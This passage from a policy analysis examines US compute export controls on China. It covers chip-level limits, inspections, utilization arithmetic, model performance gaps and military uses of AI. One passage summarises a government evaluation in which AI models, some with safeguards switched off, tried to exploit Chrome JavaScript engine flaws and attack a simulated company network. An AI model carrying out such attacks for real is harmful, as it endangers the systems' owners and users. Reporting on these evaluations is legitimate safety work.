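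Congress seems to have backed away from the idea of disabling chips. In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill that would also keep chips from starting without a proper export license. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act instead prohibits features that could disable chips without due process, and it delays slowing chips down until after a feasibility study. Caution is reasonable, because whoever issues the codes could shut down hospitals and banks as easily as weapons laboratories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any such step.

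### Monitors beside the chips

A monitor next to the chip can collect evidence about the job the chip is running. One type copies some of the data that chips send each other. Another measures physical signals such as power use. Scher and Thiergart discuss a third type, a secure processor sealed in a case with the chip. This processor could save samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip can communicate with.

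In rough outline, the operator would declare every job that the cluster ran. Inspectors would rerun a small random sample of that work on a computer both sides trust and see whether the results match. They would then compare the cluster's power use with the declared work to look for undeclared chip-hours. If nearly all the time is accounted for, there isn't enough left for a forbidden training run.

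Random inspections catch long jobs much more reliably than short ones. DeepSeek's V3 took about 1,300 hours to train. If a state ran such a job under a false description and inspectors checked a random 1 percent of the hours, the chance of missing it would be about 2 in a million, assuming every check exposes the lie. If only one check in ten did, the chance would rise to 27 percent. A ten-hour job to adapt a model to military data would escape about 90 percent of the time even with perfect checks.

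Little of this technology exists yet. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years later, there is no public sign of one on a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart call a computer that both sides trust "a tall order", and they doubt that power readings alone would reveal what a chip is doing if a state tried to disguise it. All of these devices need the state's consent, because somebody has to install them and return to check them.

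### Inspections

Inspectors could start now, without new technology, if states let them in. Scher and Thiergart describe them visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. This is slow and intrusive, but they argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technical tools. Counting chips doesn't show what the chips are computing, so inspectors looking for secret military jobs would also need records, staff interviews and probably some access to code.

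The closest existing form of outside control is the end-use check, in which American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether a controlled product is where it should be. Checks in China need the cooperation of the commerce ministry, which for years often delayed them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company would face tighter rules, and that after another 60 days it could be put on the trade blacklist. Checks resumed, and in December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of buyers it couldn't verify. So a state may consent to checks when refusing would hurt its companies. Nvidia says that it also visits customers after delivery, but a seller has less power than a government to insist on a visit and more to lose if it finds a problem.

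### Chips in the owner's hands

The basic weakness of every on-chip limit is that the state being watched owns the chip. Location checks and expiring licenses depend on secrets and circuits inside the chip, which the state's engineers can study for years in their own building with good equipment. Companies design most security features to stop thieves and hackers who have far less time and money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, concludes that technical checks on and beside the chips "will likely be circumventable" until researchers make substantial progress.

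A limit that a state eventually defeats could still help inspectors, though. Leading developers have trained on a given generation of chips for only about four years, so a limit that took three years to defeat would have held for most of that period. This would help as long as the next generation of chips didn't have the same flaw.

The main reply to the problem is to use several kinds of check at once. The RAND working paper proposes six layers:

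1. Security features in the chips themselves.
2. Devices that record data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure signals such as power use.
4. Programs that encourage and protect whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Ordinary intelligence work by other states.

A state that cheats has to get past all six layers. If each layer had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret training run, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88 percent.

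The layers wouldn't be fully independent. The state controls the building that houses the first three, so whatever lets it defeat one may help it defeat the others. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the chance would drop to 76 percent, which is still fairly good. Adding layers also produces more false alarms. If each layer raised one false alarm every 20 years at a given site, six layers would raise one about every three years, and some governments would use those mistakes to discredit the whole system.

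The 30 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has tested these layers against a state. Whistleblowers may be the weakest layer in this case. Their value depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, according to the paper. Biopreparat lasted 15 years before a senior insider defected. The proposal also covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. It could catch a secret frontier training run in a declared data center, but it isn't meant to catch most of the military uses of AI in the PLA's tenders.

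### Will states agree?

Governments are especially reluctant to let foreigners into military sites, where inspectors might learn things unrelated to AI. One answer in the RAND paper is to treat refusal as a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. In 1993, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and announced that it would leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The refusal alerted other countries and led to a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, but the country tested a bomb in 2006.

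States sometimes accept inspection of their most sensitive bases when the other side does too. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors made more than 300 visits to each other's nuclear forces between 2011 and 2020. The visits stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Warheads and missiles are easier to inspect than computers, since an inspector can count them without learning how they work.

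China also distrusts controls inside American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia has denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware (Briefly). The regulator may also have wanted to push buyers toward Huawei. But the concern has some basis, because Foster's original plan would have let the US government decide which chips could start.

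Nvidia has published the source code of its monitoring program, so Chinese engineers can check what it collects, but they can't check the chip's design in the same way. The RAND paper proposes devices that both sides examine before use, ideally with open designs. That would probably mean fitting the same devices to American clusters, including those used for Pentagon work, and neither government has publicly offered to do so.

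## What does this imply for compute controls?

Outsiders have little control over what a state does with chips it already holds, so compute controls have to work mainly by limiting how many chips it gets. How much a shortage hurts depends partly on how well the state runs its chips and who gets to use them first.

### Efficiency against quantity

Suppose two states each put 100,000 H100s into a 90-day training run. The first matches a strong commercial operator, with 90 percent of its chips in service and 35 percent utilization. The second has only 50 percent in service and 15 percent utilization, which is poor but believable, since Meituan's engineers may have started near 13 percent utilization.

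| | Good use | Poor use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of peak speed delivered | 31.5% | 7.5% |
| Useful compute in 90 days | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | about 41,000 | about 171,000 |

The good operator gets 4.2 times as much work out of the same hardware. If two states have similar numbers of chips, that difference could determine which one trains the larger model.

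How well each side uses its chips matters much less when one side has hundreds of times more of them. The covert project in the AI 2040 scenario has 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the world has 200 million, or 400 times as many. If the covert project ran its chips well and everyone else ran theirs badly, the world would still do 95 times as much useful work. Counting only the half of the world's chips that does AI research, the ratio would be about 48. Even that is too low, because the companies the project competes with are among the best at running chips.

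The gap between the United States and China is smaller. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much compute as China. If China ran all its chips well and the United States ran all its chips badly, the American lead would fall to about 2.4 times. A full American national effort would leave even more room for waste. Berg and Ho calculate that a project on the scale of Apollo could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents, more than 13 times the total in China at the end of 2025.

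A fourfold gain also happens only once. If training compute for leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, moving from poor to good use of its chips offsets about 11 months of that growth for the state. After that, it needs more chips to keep up.

### The military can go first

These comparisons treat a country's chips as one pool, but a government can decide who uses them first. Suppose China holds 2 million H100-equivalents and reserves 100,000, or 5 percent, for a military project. If controls had kept out half of the chips, the project could still get its 100,000, which would be 10 percent of the total. Everyone else would have 900,000 instead of 1.9 million, a cut of 53 percent.

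Barath Harithas of CSIS made a similar argument about commercial laboratories. He estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million for the United States. He thought these totals mattered less than whether China could concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the leading American laboratories. He thought China could already match a cluster of 100,000 chips and might keep up as clusters grew to 500,000. But he expected concentrating chips in this way to "hit a wall" when a single model needs millions of them, which he thought could happen by 2030.

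The size of the project therefore matters more than anything else:

| Project | H100-equivalents | Share of 2 million | Share of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a model to 200,000 soldiers at once | 4,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 chips, run well | 100,000 | 5% | 10% |
| The same useful compute, run badly | 420,000 | 21% | 42% |
| A cluster like GPT-6 Astra's | 250,000 | 12.5% | 25% |
| A cluster five times larger | 1,250,000 | 62.5% | More than the total |

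Halving the country's chip stock makes almost no difference to the first two projects. A cluster like GPT-6 Astra's would become painful to build, because the government would have to take a quarter of the country's chips from companies that train the models its military downloads. The last row shows roughly the size of cluster the leading laboratories would have a year later if clusters grew as fast as training compute has. A state under compute controls could not build a cluster that large even by taking its civilian users' chips.

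These percentages are rough. China's 2 million H100-equivalents include about 900,000 from Chinese chipmakers and 224,000 from H20s, which are slow at training. Perhaps 700,000 to 900,000 are foreign chips well suited to training, and a project that wanted 100,000 of those would take 11 to 14 percent of them. But the stock has grown since the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents suitable for frontier training, a third of all they could use for that purpose, which leaves about 2.4 million that they didn't rent.

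A secret military project would have good reasons to avoid renting foreign chips, since the provider can see who the customer is and cut off access. The November rule on renting chips therefore affects almost entirely companies at first. It affects the military later, by changing the quality of the commercial models available to download.

Among companies, the chip shortage first affects the laboratories that train large models. The founder of an education technology company told AFP that firms building AI into their products had felt minimal effects, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). In the same article, Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia expected "relatively acute pressure" on training large models and building data centers.

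### How far Chinese models trail

If controls slow China's laboratories, the effect should show up in their models. Several groups have measured how far China's best models trail America's, usually by finding how long ago an American model reached the same score.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the US frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
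| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* | Kimi K3.1 Pro at the release of its weights | 64 days |

The first two rows measure different things. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and most but not all of the best ones are Chinese. CAISI is the US government's center for testing AI models. The last row comes from the researcher Sebastian Raschka, who found that most major open models trailed by two to six months at release.

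Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different tests. CAISI included some private tests, and V4 did worse on them than DeepSeek's own report had suggested. Raschka used an old version of a public index to compare models from different years, but old tests may not distinguish the newest models well. On a newer index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in late November, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

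A small lead in test scores can take months to gain. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the top American model scored only 2.7 percent higher than the top Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

The trend is unclear too. CAISI concluded in the spring that the gap was widening, but Artificial Analysis's index showed it roughly constant at the time, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The safest summary is a gap of four to eight months on most tests, and the November rule is too recent to have changed it.

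A gap of a few months can matter a great deal for military tasks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

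### Do controls buy time?

Supporters of compute controls usually argue that the controls keep the most capable AI out of reach and preserve an American lead. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants that lead to be as large as possible so that democracies can slow AI development without China overtaking them.

The best new evidence comes from Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi, which trains on rented chips and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The person said domestic capacity couldn't make up the difference and Kimi K4 might slip to around the middle of 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten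 Chinese AI model development*).

One anonymous person's forecast is weak evidence, and it describes a complete cutoff, which may not happen. Moonshot has been trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The forecast still fits the argument about priority, because a company that has to compete for rented chips has no government to give it first access.

The effect of compute controls on Chinese release dates is hard to isolate because American laboratories have also become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, partly because of these defenses. The rental rule could push the release into 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings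 Institution said the two measures affect different stages of development. Blocking distillation hurts post-training, and therefore the updates between major releases, while losing rented chips hurts the large initial training runs for the next flagship models.

ChinaTalk estimated how much the rental rule alone would delay the growth of China's compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. By the end of 2028, the delay is a little more than a month for every 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops. The article's headline figure of six months therefore implies that the rule stops about half of that compute.

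The rule's effect depends mostly on how broadly BIS reads its exemption for compute that customers use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the ones that choose the next video in an app. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state at the center of this trade, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this is probably ByteDance. A broad reading of the exemption could leave a large part of the rented compute available.

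Losing six months of compute may set models back by less than six months, because developers who follow others can copy published methods, distill or steal models, and concentrate their chips. If models did fall behind by the full six months, the average gap Epoch AI reports would grow from seven months to 13, close to the widest it has measured since 2023.

The narrow gap between American and Chinese AI is better evidence that U.S. chip controls leaked than that chips don't matter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying China compute doesn't preserve a lead, because the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. Two or three months is at the low end of the published estimates. More important, Chinese laboratories were not short of good American chips during that period. ChinaTalk cites an analysis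 by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips for six leading models. They could have got those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

Controls do seem to give the United States extra time at the frontier, probably months rather than years so far. The value of those months depends on how the country uses them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. In a few months, software companies could use the best models to fix flaws before foreign militaries have an equally good model to find them.

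### Small military jobs

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that controls don't affect China's military at all, because China doesn't need American chips to build its armed forces. A more careful version of this view is that most military uses of AI need so few chips that no plausible limit would prevent them.

The second version is right about the jobs in the PLA's published requests. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2025 request for a single server with H20s to run a simulation system. China's best open models don't need much hardware either. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips to run Kimi K3 on software that many operators use, and 64 or more in Mozilla's recommended setup. A service with many users would need more than the minimum. Eight GB300s amount to roughly 20 H100-equivalents,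 or 0.001 percent of the compute inside China.

A military with even less hardware would have to use somewhat weaker models. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. But these models can still translate documents and sort images.

Controls can still affect the PLA, though, because the models it downloads come from laboratories that need tens of thousands of chips. A chip shortage at those laboratories affects how good the PLA's software is. Controls can't keep AI out of China's armed forces, but they can affect which generation of AI those forces run.

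### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

A third position is that cutting China off from American chips makes it build its own faster. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that Chinese chip production has grown along with American restrictions, and that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficiency improvements that Chinese laboratories have published. Recent evidence supports the claim about production. The Korea Times reports that, according to Alibaba's chief executive, the company is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips.

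The controls surely gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided. There is less evidence that the controls changed the government's plans. China set out to control its own chip supply in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls, and repeated the goal in its 2017 AI strategy, as the House Select Committee on the CCP points out. Selling China more chips might not change that goal either. Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's semiconductor association, has said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

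A country that wants more chips still needs the machines to make them. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that chips should be judged by their quality multiplied by their number, and that Huawei's published plans through 2028 show quality stalling because its factories are probably stuck at 7 nanometers. Huawei is doing better on the links between chips. According to Epoch AI, it replaced a standard connection that was less than a tenth as fast as Nvidia's with its own, which is a little under half as fast as Nvidia's. Qian argues that China's abundant electricity helps it run inefficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

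Controls on finished chips raise demand for Chinese chips, while controls on chipmaking machines limit how many China can make. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, forecasts that China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement is mediocre. Strong enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. These dates are guesses about events a decade away, but the logic is sound. A government that restricts chips but leaves the equipment trade open accepts most of the policy's drawbacks for a temporary benefit.

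Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term and China's industry to become less exposed to foreign supply cuts over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western systems. If they can, export controls on chips will become much less effective, and controls on equipment will matter more.

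### Running AI at scale

Heim and others think the debate focuses too much on whose model is best. Heim describes AI systems as virtual employees and argues that the number a country can employ depends directly on its compute. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies.

This argument has become stronger as developers use more inference to make models as well as to run them. Post-training relies heavily on models generating answers and learning from the results. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would grow from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026, while initial training's share would fall from 67 percent to 7 percent.

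In *Ban the H20*, Somala concluded from this shift that American controls targeting training hardware leave China free to build up inference capacity, and that China's scattered data centers become more useful. The idle centers in western provinces could be worth more in 2027 than in 2024.

There are already signs of shortage. Moonshot came close to its server limit after it released Kimi K3 and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. But the pause affected civilian customers, and a military could have had first use of the same servers.

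Whether compute controls constrain the armed forces' use of AI depends on how many copies of a model they want to run. An H100 can serve about 50 people chatting with a mid-sized model, so 4,000 chips would cover 200,000 users, and controls would never constrain that use. Demand for AI agents isn't limited by the number of users. A cyber command could run 100,000 chips' worth of agents searching for flaws in foreign software and still find a use for another 100,000. If both sides want as many agents as they can run, the side with more chips can run more, and good utilization only narrows the gap. This is the only military use where a limit on the number of chips matters even if nobody trains a frontier model. How soon it will matter is uncertain, because agents also need targets, data and people to act on what they find.

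### Controls that survive full use

If the common view is right that a state will get full value from every chip it holds, some compute controls would still work, but others would be nearly useless.

| Control | If the state uses its chips fully |
|---|---|
| Limits on the number of chips sold or rented | Still works, since fewer chips do less work |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment and memory | Still works, since the state can make fewer and weaker chips |
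| Chips with slow arithmetic | Still limits training, much less so inference |
| Chips with slow links only | Mostly fails, as DeepSeek's V3 showed |
| Promises about users and purposes | Fails unless someone can check |

Limits on quantity still work when a state runs its chips as well as anyone can, because its computing power then depends only on how many chips it has and how fast they are. But the limit has to be low. The 879,000 chips that BIS has approved for China would add more than 40 percent to the 2 million H100-equivalents already there, if Nvidia shipped them and each counted as about one H100. Refusing applications matters just as much. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without approving them, according to ChinaTalk. The two companies' request exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate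 of everything smuggled into China through 2025.

Limits on chipmaking equipment act earlier, before the chips are made. The clearest success is the Dutch ban on extreme ultraviolet machines, which covers the whole of China. Controls on the next-best machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, applied to only some Chinese factories. The House committee found that China's share of the Dutch manufacturer ASML's sales of these machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. The committee wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would extend the controls to the whole country and forbid servicing machines in advanced factories. The November rule closed another gap by stopping chip factories abroad from certifying for themselves that a Chinese design fell outside the controls. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have since paused some shipments to Chinese companies.

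Controls on weakened chips need more care, because slow arithmetic is much harder to work around than slow links. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Heim described a "typical game" in which the government draws a line and a company designs a chip just below it, and he gave the H20 as an example. The 2023 rules limited arithmetic speed but not memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 the best memory available. IFP proposed limiting memory speed as well, or requiring a license for any data center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory. Either would close that gap, but a company could still look for another specification that the rules don't limit.

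Promises about how chips will be used have the worst record. An American rule forbids exporting these chips to China for use in a supercomputer above a certain size. IFP calculated that, to obey it, Chinese companies would have had to spread the 1.3 million H20s they had ordered by 2025 across around 500 separate data centers, each with fewer than about 2,700 chips. IFP also found that Tencent had very likely broken the rule already by training a large model on H20s. The American government then told Nvidia that it needed an export license because of the supercomputer risk. The rule gave the government legal grounds to stop sales, but it didn't control what happened to chips that had already arrived.

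Restrictions on military buyers fall in the same category. They make each purchase slower and more expensive, which is of some use against a small unit with a three-month deadline. But a policy that relies on them to keep chips from a priority project can work only if the state doesn't put its military first.

### Planning for an unknown efficiency

A planner setting compute limits rarely knows how well the other side runs its chips. For a limit meant to prevent something, the safe assumption is that the other side runs them as well as a good commercial operator, with about 90 percent of chips in service and 35 percent utilization. Assuming peak speed would give too high an estimate, and basing the estimate on an idle county data center would give one that is too low.

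The assumption about how well chips are used determines how small a cluster inspectors have to look for. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP and inspectors want to find every cluster that could do one in 90 days. If they assume good use, they have to look for clusters as small as about 4,100 H100s. If they assume poor use, they look only for clusters of about 17,100 or more, and a good operator could build one just under that size and exceed the limit fourfold. The larger cluster would draw about 17 megawatts, which outsiders can probably find in satellite images, but the smaller would draw only about 4, which they often can't. Inspectors who assume good use therefore need other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory.

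Assuming that an adversary will perform at its best also has drawbacks. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, based largely on what its industry could make. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the estimate was 10 to 25 launchers in place. The supposed "missile gap" had meanwhile helped justify a large American buildup. Qian sees a similar habit in debates about Chinese AI, where people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. To estimate what a rival has done, rather than decide what a limit should prevent, planners should use a range of efficiencies and look for evidence of results.

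Better counts of China's chips would make estimates of its useful compute more precise. ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute at the end of 2025 is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 2.7. Efficiency is uncertain by a further factor of four, so the highest estimate of useful compute is about 11 times the lowest. Governments can narrow the range for total compute by tracking chip sales, and they can learn about efficiency from technical reports like DeepSeek's and Meituan's. A secret project won't publish such a report, but it would probably hire engineers from companies that do, so its efficiency may be similar.

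Any limit also goes out of date. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after about 16 months their effect will exceed the whole difference between good and poor use of the chips. A threshold of 4,100 chips would have to fall to about 1,400 after one year and 450 after two to offer the same protection. Harithas warns that the United States may learn of major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen. With a threefold annual gain, a two-year-old estimate could be wrong by a factor of nine even if the planner had counted every chip correctly.
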